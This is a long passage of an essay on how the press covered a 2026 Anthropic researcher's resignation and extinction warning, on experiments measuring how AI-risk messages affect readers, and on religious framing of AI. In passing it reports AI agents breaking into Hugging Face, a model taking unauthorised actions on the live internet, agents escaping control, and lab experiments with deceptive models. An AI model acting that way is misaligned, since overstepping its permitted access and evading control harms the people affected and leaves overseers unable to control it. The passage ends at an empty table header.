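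Politicians responded within a day. Senator Bernie Sanders said on Wednesday that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Britain's Cabinet Office told CBS News that the country would continue testing the most advanced models (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). That evening, the BBC's current-affairs programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure.

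Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the AP's request for comment. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) lists the three steps he proposed: permanent employee-level access for independent evaluators, shared safety standards among firms in democratic countries, and international co-operation. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access.

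The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump on Sunday blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen". Hinton addressed a briefing for senators at the Capitol the following Wednesday, according to a picture caption in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

Others had left with warnings before Coxon. El Observador lists eleven earlier public exits, including that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 writing that the world was in peril. Coxon's warning probably drew more coverage because the July break-ins gave editors a real event to report alongside the forecast. Hubinger's reply also helped, because reporters usually get a denial or silence from the employer, and this time a colleague still at the company agreed in public and gave a number.

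### What the reports kept and dropped

Coxon had described what other people believe *could* happen. On Wednesday morning, the American site Mediaite published Durante (2026), *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Burns It All Down as He Quits*, under a headline in which he warns that AI "will kill us all" within a decade. The quoted words appear in none of the posts the article reproduces. The deadline is also different. Coxon's was the end of the decade, about four years away, while the ten-year period was Hubinger's.

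Press reports changed Hubinger's estimate in similar ways. He put the chance at "more than 10%", but the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, gives it as 10%. Maxwell's summary mentions that current risks are low, but it applies the estimate only "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in Hubinger's posts. He seems to have meant the overall chance, with whatever safeguards people manage to build. The headline of Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* goes further and describes extinction within a decade as something the companies *know* could happen, though the article correctly gives the figure as one man's belief.

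Two outlets printed the same AP story under different headlines. Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) is plain. In Fortune's headline, Coxon quit "in alarm at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", which wrongly places all three years at one company and hints at a secret discovery. In the AP's own text, the three years correctly cover both companies. In this case, the headline introduced an exaggeration that was not in the reporting.

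Other outlets were more careful. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* describes the figure as Hubinger's personal view and notes that Anthropic had not officially assigned any probability to extinction. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* has an alarming headline but quotes the clarification about present models in full. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* has a joke under its headline comparing the odds with the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs.

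| Report | Hubinger's figure | His remark that present models pose a low risk | Coxon's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaleej Times | Left out | Left out | Reported in detail |
| Fortune (AP) | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Durante | Reported | Quoted, but misread | Left out |
| CBS News | Reported | Left out | Left out |
| Hindustan Times | Reported | Reported | Left out |
| Tom's Hardware | Reported | Left out | Only the appeal to researchers |
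| Financial Express | Reported as a personal view | Reported | Reported |

Seven reports are too few to give a rate for the whole press, and some reporters may have filed before Hubinger clarified his view. Still, the reports most often left out Coxon's proposals. Only two of the seven mentioned that he wanted companies to coordinate and might accept a temporary ban. Readers of the other five learned that he was frightened and had quit, but not that he thought something could be done.

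In the oddest case, Durante misread Hubinger. He wrote that Hubinger considered human extinction unlikely, directly above a quotation in which Hubinger says only that the risk *from present models* is low. The article therefore makes Hubinger sound more reassuring than he was, even though its headline is more alarming than Coxon's words.

### Hinton on Newsnight

Broadcasting shortened the warning again. When the presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10%, he first said the question was hard because people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him as then saying that it would be "very foolish" to think the risk was as low as 1% and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

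Derbyshire then repeated the 10% to him. He said yes, and she replied, "Wow… oh my God." *Newsnight* used those lines as the caption for the clip it posted on X. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reproduces the caption and adds the hedges it left out, but The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) includes only the short exchange and people's reactions to it. Several reactions were about the presenter, including one user's comment that things were getting real "when the anchors are breaking character".

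Presenters have no special knowledge of AI, but audiences expect them to stay calm, so those viewers took the presenter's shock as a sign of how bad the news was. The caption also left out Hinton's remedy, which was to work out how to design AI so that it would not want to get rid of people.

How much the missing hedge matters is debatable. Saying that nobody knows the risk doesn't mean it is probably fine, and Hinton had ruled out a very low figure. But an audience that hears only "10%" may think someone calculated it. According to the Chinese technology site DoNews, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in September that the number was based on neither science nor research, and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific.

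Hinton responded in an interview with The Guardian the following month, saying he was not predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. Nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. If he used the number to mean "take this seriously", a headline that shortens "more than 10%" to "10%" does little harm. Omitting the admission that nobody can estimate the risk does far more harm, because it presents a figure of speech as a measurement. DoNews reported Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20% over the coming *decades*, whereas *Newsnight* had asked about one decade, so the timeframe is no more certain than the percentage.

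### How much AI news is about extinction

Content analysis, in which researchers classify a large set of articles by the same rules, is a better guide to ordinary coverage than one month of alarm. The best-known study of British coverage is *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford. They examined 760 articles published by six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to a company's product, announcement or initiative. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.

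In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz examined thirty years of The New York Times. They found that discussion of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worry about losing control of the technology grew towards the end of the period.

Both studies predate ChatGPT, so neither can show what share of today's coverage concerns extinction. They do show that AI coverage before the September warnings centred on company news and was mostly positive about it. The mood changed that month, but the coverage still depended on people from the industry. Durante, Hindustan Times and Tom's Hardware relied only on Coxon and Hubinger, and Khaleej Times only on Coxon. CBS News added OpenAI's chief scientist and a British government spokesperson. The AP quoted Sanders and the United Nations human rights chief, and mentioned unnamed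 sceptics who think companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. None of these six reports quoted a named researcher from outside the industry who disputed the forecast.

This is partly because a reporter can copy a post in minutes, while quoting an independent researcher means reaching one by telephone and hearing why a probability is hard to assess. A resignation is also easy to report because it involves a specific date and person, and reporters can describe it accurately without deciding whether the person is right.

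### Robots, films and photographs

Editors also have to illustrate these stories, and a superintelligence has no appearance. They have usually used a film robot, most often the metal skeleton from *The Terminator*. Unlike a photograph of a data centre, the skeleton is instantly recognisable and shows that the subject is machines killing people.

The plot of the *Terminator* films is much older than the films themselves. In *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball traces it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which mass-produced workers rebel and wipe out humanity. Čapek called them robots, from the Czech word for forced labour. Ball argues that the films' malevolent computer system, Skynet, is a short step from these robots.

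Sometimes the people journalists quote make the comparison to science fiction themselves. Musk testified in court in 2026 that he feared a "Terminator outcome", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*. An editor who puts a picture of a robot above that story is illustrating Musk's own words.

The film tells a different story from the one most researchers tell. Skynet hates people and fights a war against them. In MIRI's argument, set out in the first section, a capable machine with a mistaken goal is enough to cause a catastrophe, even without malice. Ma's headline for Fortune is closer to this argument. It quotes Hinton saying that an AI "may derive subgoals" that lead it to want to get rid of people. A subgoal is a step the system adopts on the way to whatever its users asked for, which is hard to show in a photograph.

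In September, Fortune, Newsday and The Times of Israel illustrated the story with the same AP photograph instead of a picture of a robot. The photograph, taken in February, shows Anthropic's website and logos on a computer screen. It is dull but accurate, and it connects the story to a company that readers can hold responsible.

The evidence that films affect people's beliefs is weaker than the complaints about them suggest. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed a representative sample of the British public and found that 42% could give a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. This confusion would be expected if people learned about AI from films, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that films caused it. Toys, factory machines and newspaper pictures could also have contributed.

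It is also unclear whether a film would make someone take warnings more or less seriously. *The Terminator* makes a machine uprising easy to imagine, but it also makes a sincere warning sound like a film plot. Hinton addressed this resemblance to fiction in his October interview. He said that agents escaping control and learning to communicate with one another had been pure fantasy a few years earlier, but had now happened.

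### Whom reporters treat as experts

Ball's main complaint is about the press's treatment of its sources. He found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a political scramble, when Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and MIRI had been making the same claim for years. Despite the extensive coverage, he saw "remarkably" little examination of where Coxon's and Hubinger's beliefs came from. Reporters seemed to assume that the people who make the technology must know best.

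Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington whom Ball quotes, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argues that reporters too readily believe people inside the industry, whether they promise great benefits or predict catastrophe, and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender wants the coverage to include many kinds of expertise, because the subject includes the power of technology companies as well as the behaviour of software.

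Ball accepts that AI is dangerous. He lists job losses, stolen intellectual property, disinformation and possible help with biological weapons, and points out that none of these requires a machine able to kill everyone. He worries that the extinction story draws attention away from them. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, told him that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave today's technology ungoverned.

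The job titles in the September reports support part of this criticism. Ball calls Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers". Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls Hubinger "a serving executive" and his statement "unprompted", although he was replying to Coxon. Tom's Hardware called him a security researcher. Readers would give his statement quite different weight depending on which description they saw.

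But Stanciuc also gives the best reason for listening to Hubinger, who is responsible for the work he was describing and was neither leaking nor leaving with a grievance. People inside these companies see models months before anyone else and know what their colleagues are worried about. The public learned of the July break-ins largely because the companies disclosed them. Outsiders also cannot always check for themselves. CBS News reported that Anthropic had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States, including the UK AI Security Institute. And after July, some of what people warn about as loss of control can no longer be called "future fantasy".

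Both sides have a point because the two men made several kinds of claim at once. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, he is describing the work of his own department, which hardly anyone knows better. Coxon based his statement that executives are more frightened in private on conversations he heard. It could be true, but he named nobody, and a reporter could have asked other employees whether they had heard the same. The 10% estimate, however, depends on how fast AI will improve, how governments will react and whether a system that does not exist would turn on people, and working at Anthropic helps only a little in answering those questions. Hinton, who has a Nobel prize and decades of experience in the field, said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

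Most of the September coverage presented all of these claims as equally authoritative. Financial Express came closest to separating them by labelling the percentage as a personal estimate and explaining that Anthropic's experiments with deceptive models took place under controlled conditions. Stanciuc also warned readers to be precise about what such a probability is. Both did this without a critic from outside the industry, though one would have helped with the claims that outsiders can judge.

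Outsiders can already test some insider claims. According to Eastern Eye, the UK AI Security Institute separately reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during security tests. The access that Amodei and Altman promised to independent evaluators matters to journalism as well as safety, because an evaluator who can see what employees see, but does not work for the company, can tell a reporter whether an insider's account of its systems is right.

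## What warnings do to the people who read them

In September 2026, some Britons told Opinium that warnings had made them use AI less. They may be right, but a poll cannot establish that the warnings were the cause. To find out what a warning does, researchers have to control who reads it.

Researchers test how warnings affect readers with a *framing experiment*. A computer randomly assigns each participant one of several texts. One group may read that AI could wipe out humanity and another that it discriminates against job applicants, while a control group reads something neutral or nothing at all. Everyone then answers the same questions. In a large sample, random assignment gives the groups a similar mix of ages, political views and existing worries. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the texts are the likely cause.

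Studies without a control group tend to report larger effects. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. But the material was meant to concern them, and they were judging their own change of mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. These people had chosen to attend, and the study did not survey a similar group who stayed at home. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and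 none raised it.

### Extinction stories and present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. The reasoning is that attention is limited, so the more people think about extinction, the less they think about biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs. Some critics add that this suits technology companies, because a debate about future machines draws scrutiny away from their current products.

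In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether readers' minds work this way. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

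The control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five, each with the story's opening lines. One group saw only stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only stories about present harms, and a third only good news. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' stories would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how much reading the extinction headlines changed these ratings, compared with reading no headlines.

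| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

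The asterisks mark results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of them would look true by chance alone at the usual threshold.

The extinction stories raised belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it. In the third experiment, participants, including those who had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

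The one contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That is the largest effect in the table, and it only just missed the significance threshold after correction. Present harms such as biased hiring software may well seem smaller to someone who has just read about extinction. But the effect did not reappear in the third experiment, where the published figures imply a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4. The third experiment was not an exact repeat: it included no Britons, and it asked each person to rate every statement about each kind of outcome instead of one picked at random. A small contrast effect is still possible, though a large one looks unlikely.

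It would be hard to accuse Hoes and Gilardi of favouring those who warn of extinction. Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result on social media. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but points out that any bias would have been against the extinction warnings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

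The experiments measured people's opinions after they read five headlines once. Months of such headlines might have a larger effect, or readers might stop noticing them. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading any alarming news about AI.

A bigger limitation is that a rating scale lets people worry about everything at once. A front page has only one lead story and a parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, so extinction can take space from other subjects even if nobody's worries have changed. The first two experiments included rankings, which force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their published conclusion on the ratings. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open what happens to funding, political agendas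 and regulators' attention, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

Governments' actions after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 give mixed evidence on whether such warnings draw attention away from AI's other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic dangers. At the Bletchley Park summit days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers had said that existing international bodies were better suited to those other problems. Neither case shows what the agenda would have been without the warnings.

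Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and hype and so diverts attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted the money, and the faster development that followed increased the fear. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives can distract from current harms when they resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves. An experiment on newspaper readers cannot settle that complaint, because it is about lobbying.

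### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners mostly want to know which warning will get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested eighteen messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered fifteen questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best. Extinction ranked last of six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

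This method ranks the messages but doesn't measure the effect of any of them, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade people and the highest-ranked might not. The Seismic Foundation and the other organisations behind the test also want to mobilise the public over AI, and they conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

How compelling people find an argument can also be a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test of eleven arguments on about 570 Americans. One was a dummy argument, only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the danger.

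The real arguments had little effect either. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3%. In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while only 7 raised it. The samples were small and the analysis was casual, but the reversal matters because people often see a warning alongside a rebuttal, which most experiments on AI warnings leave out.

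Warnings about work have a clearer effect on what people want from government. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points.

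When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they no longer found a difference between the groups. The effect faded even though participants had read the statement much more thoroughly than people read a newspaper, since they had to answer questions about it correctly to continue the original survey. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, so people had plenty of other news to think about. A single warning may also be too little to shift opinion for long.

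Telling people that the danger is close does not seem to make a warning much more persuasive. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults in March 2024 that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing work. Menon and Zhang suggest that this date may have seemed more believable. None of the dates meaningfully changed support for retraining or a universal basic income. The experiment was about jobs, but if the same holds for extinction, a deadline such as the end of the decade could make a warning less persuasive.

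The wording of a warning about AI may affect readers more than the robot pictures published with it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample, people who read a "Pandora's box" message about AI's dangers supported the technology less than people who read about social progress. Pictures of menacing film robots did not affect opinion.

### Fear and giving up

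Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages do badly partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death. They draw on *terror management theory*, a body of psychological research in which people who think about their own mortality cling more tightly to their existing beliefs. On this account, people notice a slogan such as "everyone dies" and then dismiss it. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is a difficult case for this explanation. It showed a nuclear war, and they accept that it affected opinion and policy. They reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

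The communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that frightened people try to deal with a danger if they think they can, and otherwise deal with their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. Reviews of experiments on smoking, vaccination and similar health topics have generally found that frightening messages persuade people, and that they work better when they also tell people what to do and why it will help. Most of those messages recommended something a person could do alone, such as getting vaccinated. Nobody can prevent a superintelligence alone, so a warning about AI has to convince people that collective measures such as regulation would work.

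In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles said that AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the risks, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

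The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Nine percent of its readers called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for a federal AI regulator rose after all three articles, and most after the hopeful one, though the differences between the three were not significant. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's result partly to its readers' greater belief that regulation would work, as Witte's theory would predict.

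People who read either the frightening or the hopeful article had stronger intentions than the control group to look for more information and to start conversations about the risks, which suggests they had not given up. The effects were small, and intending to talk about AI is much easier than doing so. Johanna carried out the study for a master's dissertation and warns that it tested too many things at once. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the writing could explain the results.

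Battiston and colleagues found no sign of resignation either. Their pessimistic statement had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered it by about 3 percentage points. But only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign on the petition website, and the researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read.

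The randomised tests on AI therefore give little support, at least in the short term, to the claim that frightening messages make people give up. It may still be true of some kinds of fear. Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions* reports a 2026 study of ten everyday emotions, in which fearful people supported climate policy more, while people who felt dread supported it less. The study compared feelings that people already had, so it cannot show that a message that causes dread would reduce support. Repeated warnings with no remedy might produce something closer to dread than one article does, but none of these AI experiments tested that.

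If health research is a guide, the news reports that left out Coxon's proposals dropped the most useful part of the warning.

### Who gives the warning

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of the eleven that AI Impacts tested, although campaigners often point to the famous scientists and executives who share their fears. A reader of the results suggested this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, while participants' median estimate before they read anything was 11%. The experts' figure may have been reassuring to people who already expected worse.

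In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested executives' warnings about AI on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they were reacting. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

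This suggests that a real event can persuade people who distrust the messenger. It also fits Trippenbach and colleagues' point that people need something familiar to compare a danger with. But Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other things between rounds. For example, it acknowledged in the second script that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics less resistant. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction to win support for rules.

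*Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the speaker more systematically, though with only 102 students in China. The students read invented social-media posts criticising AI, some from accounts with evident expertise and others from popular accounts without it. More emotional posts made the students more anxious about AI, whoever had written them. Oddly, the students thought AI was more useful after reading criticism from experts than after reading criticism from non-experts. Readers may also take an expert's complaint as evidence that the technology is powerful, but with a sample this small, the result needs repeating.

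None of these experiments measured how giving a warning affects the speaker's credibility. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI, not about the people or newspapers behind the headlines. Liu and colleagues chose speakers who differed in expertise but measured opinions of the technology. Battiston and colleagues asked how much people trusted governments, parties, unions and technology tycoons, but not how much they trusted the politician whose statement they had just read.

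*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found from survey data that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. It does not show whether a warning from AI scientists would make people trust them more, because it seemed candid, or less, because it confirmed the suspicion.

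Johanna came closest to measuring the harm done by alarming warnings, by asking people how credible they found each article. They found the frightening one less credible, which partly offset its effect on how they rated the risk. But a reader who doubts an article may think less of the scientists in it, the newspaper that printed it, or neither.

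## Why AI is described in religious terms

In November 2023 Sam Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI's product was "magic intelligence in the sky". Geoffrey Hinton has warned that AI has "godlike" potential, according to the University of Groningen's *Is AI a Religion?* Avi Schiffmann, creator of the wearable chatbot Friend, has compared using it to "talking to a God". All three are examples of *sacred framing*, describing AI in terms normally reserved for gods, prophets, miracles or idols. *Apocalyptic framing* describes AI as ending the present world, through ruin or salvation.

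Some of these remarks are less religious than they sound. Altman was describing something that customers reach through the cloud, so "in the sky" may be partly a joke. *AI and Religion* (Prohl, 2026) also counts Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who place AI above humanity, because he presents AI as a solution to society's central problems. That claim is ambitious but not necessarily religious, since someone could say the same of a vaccine. Ray Kurzweil did intend a religious comparison. He called his work a "spiritual quest" in 1999, and in 2005 he wrote of the need for a new religion.

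### Salvation by machine

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineering has had religious aims since the Middle Ages. Some medieval thinkers came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in Eden. Noble traced that hope through later inventors to the people who built rockets, nuclear weapons and AI. If Noble is right, Kurzweil's generation inherited its expectations of technology from people who were openly Christian.

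In *Apocalyptic AI*, religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) made a narrower claim about popular books on robots and AI. He identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies in which to live there. In texts such as the Book of Revelation, God is about to defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, and has already decided the outcome.

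*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) found the same structure in the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men value the mind and regard the body as a burden on it, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. In their books, the evolution of technology takes the place of God's plan. They say it will soon and inevitably produce machines far more intelligent than people. They also expect that it will be possible to copy a human mind into a machine, where it can live for ever in a virtual body, and that with enough computing power these minds will recreate the dead as simulations. They think a copied mind would be as good as the original, because they believe a person is a pattern in the brain and not a particular body.

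Most of these writers reject the God of the Bible, and Geraci thinks they use themes of salvation because those themes carry authority with Western readers. But religious believers and these writers might have imagined similar escapes from death independently. Geraci's best evidence for a religious influence is a comparison with Japan, where robots acquired religious associations that did not require the present world to end. In Shinto, the indigenous Japanese tradition, both natural and made objects can have spiritual power, and Shinto priests often held rituals when the first industrial robots arrived in factories. In 1928 a golden automaton looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it. Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, however, so the comparison cannot show that religion made the difference.

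Geraci also drew on a small group of authors who did not all agree. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expected people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

### "Blessed by the algorithm"

The anthropologist Beth Singler looked for religious ideas in language more casual than that of Moravec's and Kurzweil's books about the future. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) collected every tweet she could find that used the title phrase between September 2014 and October 2019, and sorted the 181 tweets by hand into seven types.

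| What the tweet was about | Number |
|---|---|
| Being blessed in general, with no reason given | 54 |
| Work from an app such as the taxi service Lyft | 33 |
| The success or failure of something the user had posted | 31 |
| How well a site's recommendations suited the user | 19 |
| Explicitly religious themes, such as altars or prayer | 15 |
| Complaints | 7 |
| Science fiction | 3 |
| More than one of these | 19 |

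The best-known example came from Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter. In March 2018 he reported hearing a Lyft driver say that the day had been great because "I've been blessed by the algorithm". Lyft's software decides which driver gets which passenger, and drivers cannot see how it does so. Singler suggests that this secrecy makes the software seem to have a will of its own. Drivers and video-makers also depend on such systems for an unsteady income, much as farmers once depended on the weather.

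According to the tweets, a user can win the algorithm's favour by being lucky, virtuous or chosen, by praying, or by having money, like the chewing-gum brand in the earliest tweet. One person accused a successful rival of making a deal with the devil. Some wrote of "algorithm gods" in the plural, probably because each platform has its own software.

It is unclear how much belief lies behind the phrase. Including the mixed tweets, 26 of the 181 (about one in seven) had explicitly religious wording beyond the phrase itself, and some of those were plainly jokes. Singler accepts that the phrase was rare and does not claim that it was spreading. She argues that jokes and metaphors can still feed into belief, because new religious movements sometimes grow out of online parody. That is possible, but tweets cannot show whether it happened here. The tweets are also about software that ranks videos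 and assigns taxis, rather than the kind of AI that people fear could end the world.

### A religion without worshippers

Prohl, a professor of religious studies at Heidelberg University, goes further and argues that AI has already become a religion, though its users don't worship machines or think of themselves as religious. She calls it "Artificial Religion" and describes three things that sustain it.

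Stories of AI as a superhuman power come from technology leaders, science fiction and *transhumanism*, the belief that people can use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. Pictures and exhibitions make those stories feel real. One popular image copies Michelangelo's scene of God creating Adam, with a robot's hand reaching towards a human one. Some museums lead visitors through dark rooms full of glowing networks but don't explain how the technology works. Chatbots also seem all-knowing because they answer almost any question within seconds, and ever-present because people have them on their phones.

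Prohl's most original point is that a chatbot replies directly, in sentences fitted to the person who asked, whereas people who pray have to decide for themselves whether a later event or feeling was a reply. Chatbot users may therefore experience being answered, which religions have usually left to interpretation.

Whether this makes AI a religion depends on the definition. Prohl defines religion as a cultural practice that gives force to assumptions beyond what anyone can verify, and makes them plausible through objects and habits. Heidelberg University's *Formations analogous to Religion* lists branding, consumerism, romantic love and identity politics alongside AI as things that resemble religion. With a definition this broad, it is not very surprising that using ChatGPT qualifies. But users can verify some of what they believe about chatbots, for example by reading the letters a chatbot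 drafts for them. The definition fits better when people ask a chatbot what will happen to them, because they cannot verify the answer when they get it.

A simpler explanation is that chatbots talk. *Could AI be the next Jesus?*, a New York Times article by Bernstein from January 2026, quotes the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who observed in 1985 that people who see some human ability in a computer tend to assume it has the others. The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn told Bernstein that gods in every tradition communicate with people, so describing another invisible intelligence in religious terms "feels almost inevitable". This explains Schiffmann's remark without any influence from medieval Christianity, but it doesn't explain why Moravec was predicting digital immortality decades before chatbots like ChatGPT existed.

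Religious language can also help the people selling AI. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Bernstein that religion can help people overcome deep scepticism and build something enormous, and that AI companies want trillions of dollars of investment. Rähme (2025) warns in *Religious studies approaches to the intersection of artificial intelligence and religion* that making AI seem mysterious can hide ethical problems and strengthen those who already hold power.

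### Apocalypse, singularity and extinction

Geraci developed his comparison for the hopeful story, in which people join the machines. Other writers have since applied it to the fear of extinction. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) calls the superintelligence in the extinction story "quasi-magical" and cites a list of dates on which people have expected the world to end. The table compares both stories with an ancient apocalypse.

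| Feature of the apocalypse | Singularity | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|
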